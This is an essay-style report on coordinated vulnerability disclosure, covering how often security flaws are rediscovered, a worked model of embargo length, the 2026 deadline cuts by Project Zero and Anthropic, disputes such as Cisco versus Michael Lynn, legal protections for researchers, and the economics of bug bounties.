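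Ozment replied that the data were poor. The database Rescorla had used often gave the wrong date for when a flaw had entered the code or been found, and it left many flaws out. Ozment went through the source code history of one version of OpenBSD, a free operating system, and dated each flaw himself over 30 months. The supply of flaws did appear to be shrinking. Two statistical models fitted the data, and their estimates of the number of flaws still to be found were about 4 and about 11. He and Stuart Schechter revisited the question in 2006 with more data and still found a decline, though it began later and was slower than he had first thought.

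Ozment also looked directly for flaws that two people had found independently. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outsiders with 182 flaws, and he asked the finders or checked their advisories to see whether they had worked separately. In 14 cases, or 7.7%, they had. This was probably an undercount, since Microsoft didn't always record a second report and the count stopped when the patch came out. He explained the overlap by noting that researchers use the same tools, and that when someone invents a new technique or draws attention to neglected software, others rush to follow. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the shared code that programs use to open images.

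Ozment's figure shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but with p at 7.7%, reporting flaws would pass Rescorla's test only if private attacks did 12 times as much damage as public ones. But Ozment's figure covers only the months in which Microsoft was writing a patch, and only finders who reported what they found, while Rescorla's p covers the whole life of the software. Rescorla also set aside the possibility that fear of embarrassment leads vendors to write safer programs, because he knew of no good data on it.

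His condition becomes much easier to meet as rediscovery becomes more common. If an attacker is certain to find the flaw eventually, reporting it is better no matter how little damage the private attacks would have done. Products that update themselves also help, because they reduce the damage from the public attacks that follow a patch.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2017, two research groups published estimates that seemed to contradict each other. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of serious flaws from four open-source projects and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

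| Software | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most second reports came quickly. In both Chrome and Android, over 60% of the repeat discoveries arrived within a month of the first report.

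These counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Once a patch is out, nobody gains much by reporting the flaw again, so the count stops there. One person connected with OpenSSL said its patches could take as little as seven days. Projects also forget to record second reports. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so even the best-known case of rediscovery is missing from the data. However, people sometimes report a flaw repeatedly under different names to collect more than one reward, which inflates the counts. Herr and colleagues lowered their Chrome and Firefox figures by about three percentage points after their first version, partly because Google's automatic testing software had been filing the same flaw more than once.

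Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a very different result in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained a private collection, spanning 2002 to 2016, of 207 zero-days (flaws that the vendor doesn't know about) and the exploits for them. Federal Times reported that 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public. About 5.7% of them came to light through someone else's work in a typical year, and less than 1% did in the first 90 days. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

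Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws each study counted. Ablon and Bogart got their collection from a vulnerability research group and believed it resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. Anyone assembling such a collection wants flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues counted whatever people reported, including flaws that several researchers with the same tools would find in the same week. About 60% of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's collection were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied only software whose code anyone can read.

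The two groups also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, including Google's own staff and testing tools. Ablon and Bogart counted secret flaws that later became public. Their sample was also small, and only about 127 of the flaws had reliable dates.

Herr and colleagues' figures are the better guide for setting a deadline, because a flaw under embargo is by definition one that somebody has reported. The RAND figures are more relevant to governments that keep flaws to themselves. Neither set measures how often an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a finder most needs to know. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, published by Lawfare, made this point about the RAND study, noting that critics of government secrecy worry about foreign spies, who don't publish the flaws they find.

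An exploit seller thought the flaws in RAND's study were unusually long-lived. He told Motherboard that in his experience a flaw lasted about a year on average and never more than three. He also said the industry had become much busier in the previous five years. If so, RAND's average, which covered 14 years, was already out of date when it was published.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of rediscovery. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that someone else is equally likely to find the flaw on any day, however long it has been secret. The chance P that at least one other person finds it during an embargo of length T is then

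P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where λ (lambda) is the rate of rediscovery. If people refind 15% of flaws within a year, which is inside the range that Herr and colleagues reported, λ is about 0.16 per year. If they refind half of all flaws within 90 days, λ is about 2.8 per year, some 17 times as high.

| Length of embargo | Slow rediscovery (15% in a year) | Fast rediscovery (half in 90 days) |
|---|---|---|
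| 90 days | 3.9% | 50% |
| 60 days | 2.6% | 37% |
| 45 days | 2.0% | 29% |
| 30 days | 1.3% | 21% |

When rediscovery is slow, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that someone else finds a flaw before the deadline by less than 3 percentage points. When rediscovery is fast, the cut lowers that chance by 29 points, but someone else still finds about one flaw in five within the 30 days.

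The table leaves out the harm done by publishing too soon. Suppose that every vendor uses all the time it has, and that an unpatched flaw is as bad when the finder publishes it as when an outsider discovers it. Some flaws will take a vendor between 30 and 90 days to fix, and a 30-day deadline makes those public without a patch. The shorter deadline does more harm than good once such flaws make up about 2.6% of the total if rediscovery is slow, or about 37% if it is fast. The real thresholds must be lower, because publication informs every attacker at once, while an outsider who finds the flaw may be another honest researcher.

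Assuming a constant daily chance of rediscovery also makes short deadlines look more protective than they are. In Chrome, 9.5% of flaws were reported again within three months. At a constant rate, about 3.3% would have been reported again in the first month, but 6.9% were. In Android, 13.9% were reported again within one month and 20.2% within three. Many rediscoveries come so soon after the first that no practical embargo is short enough to avoid them. To protect users from these, a vendor has to patch within days or find another way to shield users while it works on the patch.

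### Why the deadlines changed in November 2026

Silvanovich announced on November 13, 2026 that Project Zero would shorten its disclosure deadline in steps. Since 2021 the team had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then waited another 30 for users to install the patch. It dropped the extra 30 days immediately, so it now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

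She attributes the change to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which have made it faster to find flaws and more likely that several people will find the same one. In effect, rediscovery has moved from the table's slow column toward its fast one. Under the conditions of 2017, a 30-day deadline would have made users very little safer and forced many vendors to rush. If half of all flaws are now rediscovered within three months, a flaw kept secret until the old deadline has an even chance of being found by someone else first.

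Silvanovich gives no measured rate, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But some cases fit her account. In the autumn of 2026, the makers of PHP, the language behind many websites, patched two serious flaws. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found and reported both.

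Project Zero dropped its 30-day grace period for a different reason. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but they used to need time to work out how to exploit it, so the grace period gave users a chance to update before the team published the details. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. Withholding the details after that gives users what she calls "a false sense of secrecy". The new rule also gives vendors a reason to finish early. A vendor that releases its patch on day 20 gives users 70 days to install it before the details come out, compared with five days if it releases the patch on day 85.

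The team's growing workload was another reason for the change. The team used to find a few flaws a year in some products and now finds several a week. Under the old terms, its researchers had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed and whether the grace period applied, sometimes after several rounds of messages. A publication date that depends only on the day of the report needs no negotiation, and software can track it. Project Zero will still check whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but the result won't change the date. It keeps exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that are already public, and vendors that ask for earlier publication. It will also, rarely, grant more time, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

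Three days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its own cuts in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will publish after 30 days if they are serious and 45 if not, instead of 90. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. Much like Silvanovich, Anthropic explains the change by reporting more rediscovery as models improve, again without a figure. It adds that models can now help write the patches.

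The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero has one deadline for everything it reports. Anthropic allows 15 more days for less serious flaws. That makes sense if the aim is to limit total harm, since a vendor with too much to do should fix the dangerous flaws first.

They also disagree about what to do once a patch exists. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45, while Project Zero considers such a delay pointless. The delay gives users a few more weeks to update before less skilled attackers can exploit the flaw, but it protects almost nobody if nearly all attackers can write an exploit from the patch alone.

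### Objections from the people who write the patches

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. Their main worry was that abruptly shortening the disclosure deadline would reveal unpatched flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Project Zero agreed that secrecy still does some good in the short term, so it is shortening the deadline in stages over more than a year.

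The vendors also feared that a tight deadline would lead engineers to work on whatever Project Zero was about to publish while more dangerous flaws from other sources waited. And a vendor that knows it can't meet a deadline may stop trying, whereas Arora, Telang and Xu's argument for deadlines depends on the vendor being able to respond to the threat. Silvanovich answers that a demanding but realistic timetable will push vendors to improve how they handle reports from everyone. That is still a hope, but the results of the 60-day stage should offer some evidence before the 30-day stage begins.

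Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have a harder time keeping up, and some are far behind. Anthropic has not yet published some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it has given those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic acknowledges that it is adding to the pressure, and promises to send a patch or workaround with each report where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing an internet standard.

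Some maintainers have wondered whether to give up embargoes. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles reports for several open-source projects, wrote to the oss-security mailing list about an unending flood of flaws found with language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop working on them in secret. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a researcher who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot might help the next user find it.

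In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg Dahlman (2026) disagreed on most points. He replied that training a large model takes far longer than the 14-day embargo the list allows, so leaks by that route should not be the main concern. He also thought it mattered how someone had found the flaw. If a small free model running on a home computer can find it, others soon will. If a company spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it, the flaw may stay hidden for some time. In terms of the worked example, Dahlman argued that λ varies from flaw to flaw, and that a rule based on the flaws that are easiest to find gives up protection for the rest. The difference will shrink as cheap models improve.

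His main objection was that reports will pile up faster than maintainers can deal with them, because AI has made flaws much easier to find but the code it writes has not become secure at the same rate. Ending an embargo turns each report into an emergency that interrupts other work, without giving maintainers any more time. He wanted to keep such interruptions for cases where attackers are already active. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, similarly argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that a process based on people and trust is still needed despite the speed of AI.

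In October 2026, OpenAI proposed using the time differently, in a five-stage plan for critical flaws in software that many other products contain. The plan grew out of two months' work on the PHP flaws. The maintainers and their technical partners first confirm the flaw and test a patch, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. They then give early notice to organizations that can protect many users at once, such as a hosting company that could test a temporary defense or a security firm that could write filters to block the attack. Governments hear next, then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the people who ran the response help others install it.

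The maintainers decide who hears early, based on how many people an organization can protect, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. This partly answers Silvanovich's point about patches. If attackers can exploit a flaw on the day the patch appears, it helps to have filters in place across much of the internet by then. But every extra organization that knows about a flaw might leak it, and each stage gives someone else more time to find it. OpenAI wants the maintainers to reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers begin to use it. It has not set its own deadline for the process, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the secrecy should last.

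## How did researchers and vendors punish those who broke the norm?

Because law and contract seldom decide when a flaw may be published, vendors and researchers have enforced the norm mostly by making each other look bad. Vendors accused researchers of endangering customers, and researchers accused vendors of hiding flaws and bullying the people who found them. Five disputes between 2005 and 2021 show the consequences of such accusations. They can't show how many people followed the norm for fear of disapproval, because those people never got into a dispute.

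### Cisco and Michael Lynn, 2005

Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. According to *The Hacker's Aegis* (Bambauer and Day, 2011), he reported the flaw and Cisco patched it but would not draw attention to the patch or press customers to install it. Lynn then prepared a talk for the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that would explain the basic idea without showing how to exploit the flaw. He had warned the vendor and waited for a patch, as most vendors asked of people who found flaws.

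Cisco, ISS and the conference organizers negotiated for three weeks, according to The Register (2005). ISS withdrew the talk two days before Lynn was due to speak, and the organizers let Cisco employees rip its ten pages out of the printed proceedings. Lynn went on stage anyway, announced that he had quit his job, and described the flaw to a cheering audience. Cisco and ISS sued him and Black Hat the same day for copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract, eWeek reported. A day later Lynn and the organizers accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the talk.

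Each side accused the other of putting the public at risk. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco complained of "irresponsible public disclosure" and said it objected only to how Lynn and Black Hat had handled the flaw, not to Lynn's identifying it. Lynn, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005), thought Cisco and ISS "would rather the world be at risk".

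Lynn lost his job, and ended the talk by pointing the audience to his résumé. Black Hat dealt with lawyers for more than three months, and Cisco and ISS dropped their suit only after they had taken and wiped everything the conference held about the presentation. But LinuxSecurity reported that the suit also spurred hackers in Las Vegas to gather whatever they could about Lynn's method and try to reproduce it. Lynn obeyed the court order but told reporters he didn't regret the talk.

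### Tavis Ormandy and the Windows help system, 2010

On Saturday, June 5, 2010, Tavis Ormandy told Microsoft about a flaw in the Windows XP help system that let a malicious web page run programs on a visitor's computer. Early on June 10, European time, he posted the details to the Full Disclosure mailing list, with a working demonstration and a temporary fix he had made himself. In *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*, Ormandy (2010) argued that attackers had quite possibly studied the same component already, and that Microsoft would have ignored him if he had reported the underlying error without an exploit. He worked for Google but added that he spoke only for himself.

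Microsoft objected that Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, had gone public less than four days after reporting a Windows flaw, as quoted in Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher* (2010). It also said that attackers could easily get around the workaround he had suggested. Criminals were exploiting the flaw within about a week. Graham Cluley, a consultant at the antivirus company Sophos, asked Ormandy by name in the blog post *Tavis Ormandy* whether he was pleased with himself.

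Ormandy's defenders gave a different account of those days. According to Cisco Talos' *Defenders of Faith* (2010), he had asked Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days and published only after four days of argument produced no agreement. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, blamed Microsoft and the press for the uproar in *Hyenas of the Security Industry*, a post to the Dailydave mailing list. He counted how often each news story mentioned Ormandy's employer and found 17 mentions in one and 16 in another. The director of Microsoft's Security Response Center had mentioned it three times in one blog post, which Spengler took as a deliberate attempt to make trouble for Ormandy at work. He also accused the head of a security firm of calling for Ormandy to be fired.

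Someone who replied anonymously to Spengler was less sympathetic. They noted that the weekend had left Microsoft about three working days, and that Google had promised on its own security page that its staff would report other companies' flaws responsibly.

Spengler recalled that Ormandy had once waited seven months for Microsoft to fix a 17-year-old Windows flaw, then published it with no patch available. People thanked him that time. If Spengler is right, critics in 2010 cared more about how long Ormandy had waited than about whether a patch existed.

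Ormandy kept his job, and Microsoft patched the flaw in July, well within the 60 days he had asked for. The attempt to shame him also provoked other researchers. On July 1, a group called the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective, whose initials matched those of Microsoft's response center, published another Windows flaw. According to Computerworld's *Researchers disclose Windows zero-day bug*, the group cited hostility toward researchers, particularly Ormandy. Its members promised to publish in full whatever they found in their free time. Later that month, Microsoft stopped using the word "responsible" and, in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), reminded finders that everyone was on the same team. The timing suggests that the backlash contributed to the change, though some researchers had been urging the new name for other reasons.

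### Microsoft against Project Zero, 2015

Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw on January 11, 2015, two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, even though Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft protested in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015). He admitted that Google had kept to its announced 90-day deadline, but wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer for it. He also said that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is released.

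In Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), security researcher Robert Graham called Microsoft's protest whining and recalled that the company had spent years dictating terms to researchers when it dominated the industry. He thought 90 days was too long, but he conceded that the rule was "a nasty trick", because Google could test and ship a change far faster than Microsoft could.

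A month later, Google (2015) softened the rule. A deadline falling on a weekend or a US public holiday would move to the next working day, and a vendor with a patch scheduled for a specific day within two weeks after the deadline would get a grace period until that day. These terms would have given Microsoft its two days. Google credited outside feedback as well as its own data for the change, and Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, traced the grace period to discussions with vendors.

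This is the clearest case of criticism changing a finder's behavior, since the new terms addressed Microsoft's complaint almost exactly and came within weeks. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, judged that Google had made reasonable concessions without compromising much. Google kept the 90-day deadline and extended it from Project Zero to the rest of the company. It could easily make concessions because few vendors were missing the deadline. Of the 73 flaws that Project Zero had reported since October 2014 and vendors had fixed, 95% were fixed in time. By January 2020, Willis put the share of reports fixed within the deadline at 97.7%, so by then the team seldom had to publish an unpatched flaw.

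### CTS Labs and AMD, 2018

On March 13, 2018, CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, announced four classes of flaws in processors made by AMD. It had given AMD 24 hours' notice, though it admitted showing the report to other researchers a week earlier, according to SearchSecurity. Tom's Hardware contrasted that notice with the roughly 200 days that Google had allowed chipmakers for Meltdown and Spectre.

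Critics suspected that CTS Labs wanted to make money from a fall in AMD's share price. SecurityWeek pointed out a notice in the CTS Labs report that the firm might have "an economic interest" in the shares of the companies it wrote about. Viceroy Research, a firm that had previously advocated betting against companies' shares, got hold of the findings before publication and issued its own attack on AMD. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said the work looked "more like stock manipulation than a security advisory" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2018, *Linus Torvalds slams CTS Labs over AMD vulnerability report*).

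The flaws were real. Dan Guido, a security specialist whom CTS Labs had contacted about them, confirmed that the exploit code worked, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*. Many of the attacks required administrator access, so an intruder would already need control of the machine. The critics objected to CTS Labs' conduct and motives, and to its exaggeration of the danger.

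Axios reported that AMD's shares finished the day higher, so a bet on an immediate fall would have failed. The critics may have helped calm investors, but nobody can separate their influence from everything else that moves a share price. CTS Labs had little standing among researchers to lose, and breaking the norm got it far more press coverage than an unknown company's advisory would normally get.

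### GitHub and the Exchange exploit, 2021

In early March 2021, Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in its Exchange email server software that hackers linked to the Chinese state were already exploiting. About a week later, Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a program on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, that combined two of the flaws into a working attack. GitHub removed it within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*.

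Jang had published an exploit for an already known flaw while many customers were still installing the patch. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reported that as many as 100,000 servers had already been infected. GitHub explained that its rules forbade exploits for flaws under active attack. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reported that specialists disagreed about the removal. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a published exploit can give organizations the pressure they need to patch. Others replied that some small organizations could not patch quickly even under pressure.

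The removal did little to contain the code. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) noted that it remained available on GitLab, a competing site. The removal did more damage to the reputation of GitHub, which seemed to be protecting its owner's product.

That spring GitHub asked for comments on a draft of new rules. The final version, described in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits research that could serve attack or defense. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, and it lets users appeal removals. GitHub replaced wording that it admitted could seem hostile to such research, and it thanked researchers for the changes. The comments therefore shaped the rules, but it is less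 certain that the dispute over Jang's code prompted the review, because GitHub did not mention him.

### How disapproval costs people something

The mildest penalty is losing credit. Spengler noted that Microsoft's advisories leave out the names of finders who go public early. He thought this hardly mattered because everyone else would name them anyway. Oliver Lavery, who directed research at a security firm, disagreed, saying in CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* that official credit was "fantastic for helping people build their careers". Microsoft later expanded the reward. Its *The way we recognize our security researchers* (2019) describes a points system for people who report to the company, on top of cash payments and annual honors at Black Hat. A finder who goes straight to the public gets none of these.

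Researchers could also refuse to work with colleagues who broke the norm. Jose Nazario, a research manager at Arbor Networks, told CRN that he had "severed professional ties" with researchers who gave vendors only a few days or announced flaws on a Friday afternoon. This is a rare first-hand account of imposing a penalty, though he did not describe what those researchers did next.

Employers are easier to frighten than researchers because they have customers. Graham recalled that around 2005 Microsoft gave security consultancies so much work that it didn't have to ask them to fire its critics. Makers of Windows security products also needed Microsoft's help with engineering and marketing. The pressure on ISS to withdraw Lynn's talk and the repeated naming of Google in stories about Ormandy also targeted the researcher's employer. Independent researchers avoid this kind of pressure, but they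 have no employer to pay for a lawyer.

Conference invitations are also vulnerable. Graham and a colleague planned a Black Hat talk on a weakness in TippingPoint, a security product, after giving the vendor months to fix it. By his account, a Microsoft consultant told the organizer that the research was fake, and Graham had to demonstrate it before giving the talk. He wrote about this some ten years later and plainly held a grudge, so his account of Microsoft's motives calls for some caution.

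Vendors are punished differently, mainly by customers and reporters. In *Anti-security*, Coleman and Goerzen credit hackers with shaming software companies into patching in the 1990s and early 2000s. Lavery still thought the threat of publicity was necessary because every company does what seems best for itself. A vendor that sues a researcher may draw attention to the flaw it wanted to keep quiet, as Cisco did.

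### The law as a threat and as a shelter

Bambauer and Day place Lynn's case in a wider pattern of vendors using copyright, patents, trade secrets and trademarks to stop researchers from telling anyone else about a flaw. Vendors also used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Since software is copyrighted, a researcher who breaks such a lock to examine a program can violate the law without copying anything. Bambauer and Day warn that these legal threats encourage people who find flaws to sell them on the black market instead of publishing them.

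Some threats never led to a court case. Graham recounts that ISS, his former employer, sent him legal threats over the TippingPoint talk after Microsoft contacted the company. He says FBI agents also came to warn him off, citing national security.

Bambauer and Day proposed immunity from intellectual property suits for researchers who, in effect, followed the disclosure norm. A researcher would have to tell the vendor first, test only on her own system, keep a record, and neither sell the flaw nor turn it into a weapon.

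The later protections are more piecemeal. A vendor's safe-harbor clause does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose code is in the product. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who decides on exceptions to the DMCA, granted one for good-faith security research, but researchers must seek its renewal every three years. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, for good-faith research. Companies can still sue, and states can still prosecute under their own laws.

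Neither the DMCA exception nor the charging policy sets a waiting period before publication. Both depend mainly on whether the researcher tested carefully and meant to improve security. A researcher who tests on her own machine and publishes the same afternoon may therefore be safe from federal prosecution, and her peers' disapproval remains the main penalty for publishing too soon.

Researchers have not wanted legal protection for everyone who finds a flaw. In 2010 the group Goatse Security used a weakness in AT&T's website to collect the email addresses of 114,000 iPad owners. It made sure the hole was closed before going public, but it had not contacted AT&T directly. *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters* (Prince, 2010) quotes Sean Sullivan of the security firm F-Secure, who called the harvesting "completely irresponsible" and thought that continuing to take data after confirming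 the flaw should count as a crime.

### People whom shame did not reach

Shame works on people who want the respect of those shaming them, but the anti-security movement of the early 2000s despised the security profession and set out to humiliate it. Matt Goerzen tells the movement's history in an essay for Slayton, Muller and colleagues' *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (2024).

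In early 2001 an Icelandic hacking group launched a website calling for an end to publishing security flaws. Some supporters argued that published exploits helped unskilled attackers break into systems, which in turn helped security companies sell their services. Others resented hackers who used underground knowledge to get jobs, or wanted to keep access they would lose once flaws were patched.

The campaign turned nastier in 2002, when a group called ~el8 announced Project Mayhem. Its members broke into the accounts of well-known security professionals and published their files and emails. An allied group seized the chat channel of *Phrack*, a respected hacker magazine, and circulated an unfinished issue with forged passages that made the magazine's editors appear to support anti-security.

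The professionals' disapproval had little effect on people who wrote under pseudonyms and did not want credit from vendors. The attackers could not shame the professionals either, because they broke into so many skilled people's accounts that being a victim became almost a sign of expertise. Some onlookers thought the attacks were helping security firms find customers. The two camps also overlapped more than their rhetoric implied, since two hackers who joined a DEF CON conference talk mocking the professionals had recently worked for a security company.

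Others kept using the movement's name after it ended. In 2011 the activist network Anonymous launched "Operation Antisec" against security and intelligence contractors. In 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher published the internal emails of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to repressive governments, and later labeled a guide for imitators "antisec".

One early member, known as Digit, admitted to *Phrack* in 2003 that the talk of making the internet safer had been a cover. He and his friends wanted to keep their exploits private so the exploits would keep working. Goerzen doubts that anyone can tell how many others felt the same. Critics could attack Ormandy because he had published under his own name, on a known date. Someone who quietly uses or sells a flaw leaves no public act for other researchers to condemn. Spengler feared that treating finders like outlaws would drive more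 of them to use or sell flaws in secret.

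## What did bug bounties add?

Disapproval could discourage people from publishing a flaw too soon, but it gave nobody a reason to look for flaws, or to report one instead of keeping it secret. Bug bounties gave people a reason by paying for reports. The money usually came with conditions, so people who took it were bound by a promise to the payer about when to publish, instead of an informal expectation.

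### Who paid, and why

Netscape launched the first well-known bug bounty on October 10, 1995, according to the University of Fribourg's chronology. It offered cash and merchandise to anyone who found a security flaw in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Ellis and Bollampalli call the offer something of a stunt in *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a report on bounties for open-source software. Researchers had been announcing flaws in Netscape's browser publicly, the press had reported them, and the company wanted to hear about them privately.

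Few companies copied Netscape. In 2002 the security firm iDefense began buying flaws in other companies' products. Pedram Amini, who checked the submissions, recalls in Dennis Fisher's oral history *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021) that iDefense staff searched Bugtraq and Full Disclosure for people who had published a few advisories and wrote to them with an offer. iDefense reported each flaw to the vendor and gave its paying customers early notice. Amini's next employer, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), started a similar program in 2005.

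In 2004, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws. Its staff argued over why people who found flaws should get money when volunteers who wrote features did not. Lucas Adamski, Mozilla's director of security engineering, told Fisher one difference was that flaws already had an underground market, while nobody would pay a stranger for an unrequested feature.

Charlie Miller's case shows what could happen without a bounty. Miller had prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser for Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, but the rules allowed him to win only once. He wouldn't sell the second exploit to criminals and saw no personal benefit in telling Apple about it, so he did nothing. The exploit still worked a year later, and he used it to win the contest again. Miller acknowledged that someone else might have found the same flaw and that Safari's users had been exposed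 for the whole year.

In 2009 Miller took the microphone at CanSecWest, the Vancouver conference that then hosted Pwn2Own, while fellow researchers Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a homemade sign reading "No More Free Bugs". They complained that outsiders did for free the same work that vendors paid employees to do. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser the next year. Its example persuaded other companies to pay too, including one described in Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that already hired testers to attack its systems every week. Microsoft resisted paying for flaws until 2013.

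By then Bugcrowd and HackerOne, founded in 2011 and 2012, were running bounties for other organizations. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to test its systems in a program called Hack the Pentagon. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) credits the program with making bounties respectable. HackerOne says it has paid over $300 million for more than 400,000 valid reports. That averages about $750 per report, so the six-figure rewards in the news are far from typical.

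### What a finder agrees to

A bounty program publishes a list of the products it covers and the most it will pay for each kind of flaw. When a researcher reports a flaw, reviewers decide whether it is real, new and in a covered product. If it is, she gets paid. If someone else reported it first, she usually gets nothing, however long she worked on it.

The program also gives the finder permission to test the product within its rules, often with a safe harbor. In return she gives up some control over publication, which most programs leave to the vendor. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who manage bounty programs and found that they regularly negotiated the publication date with the finder. She therefore keeps some influence, but she negotiates with the company that decides whether to pay her.

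A researcher who dislikes these terms can report the flaw outside the program and set her own deadline, but she then gives up the reward and possibly the legal protection. Bounties thus changed the incentives for reporting flaws but did not require anyone to take part.

### What the money bought

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox.

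| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in advisories that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

Each program cost less than $200,000 a year and accounted for about a quarter of the flaws that the browser's developers patched and announced. Finifter and colleagues judged this cheaper than employing full-time researchers, by a factor of two to hundreds according to SecurityWeek. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of bounties, because an employee can also fix flaws and help prevent them. The companies got a good price partly because they did not pay hackers for unsuccessful searches. In both programs, most people who received a reward received only one.

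Higher rewards attract better reports, though not many more of them. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found that the average payment doubled while the total number of flaws reported rose only about 20%. But the monthly rate for the most sensitive services rose tenfold, from about 6 flaws in the eighteen months before the change to 20 in the six months after it. Google's programs that kept the same rewards saw no significant change. Wang and colleagues work for Google or with its data, and 26 flaws are a small sample, but the increase is too large to dismiss as chance. Some of the increase came from regular participants who turned to harder targets, and some from a few very productive newcomers.

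Newcomers matter because each researcher soon runs out of flaws to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programs on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program finds flaws about 40% as fast in its tenth month as in its first.

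Maillart and colleagues also estimated a researcher's expected payoff from a single program. If k is the number of flaws she has found there, her total reward grows as k^1.40, because later flaws tend to pay more. But the chance of getting that far falls as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives

expected payoff ∝ k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

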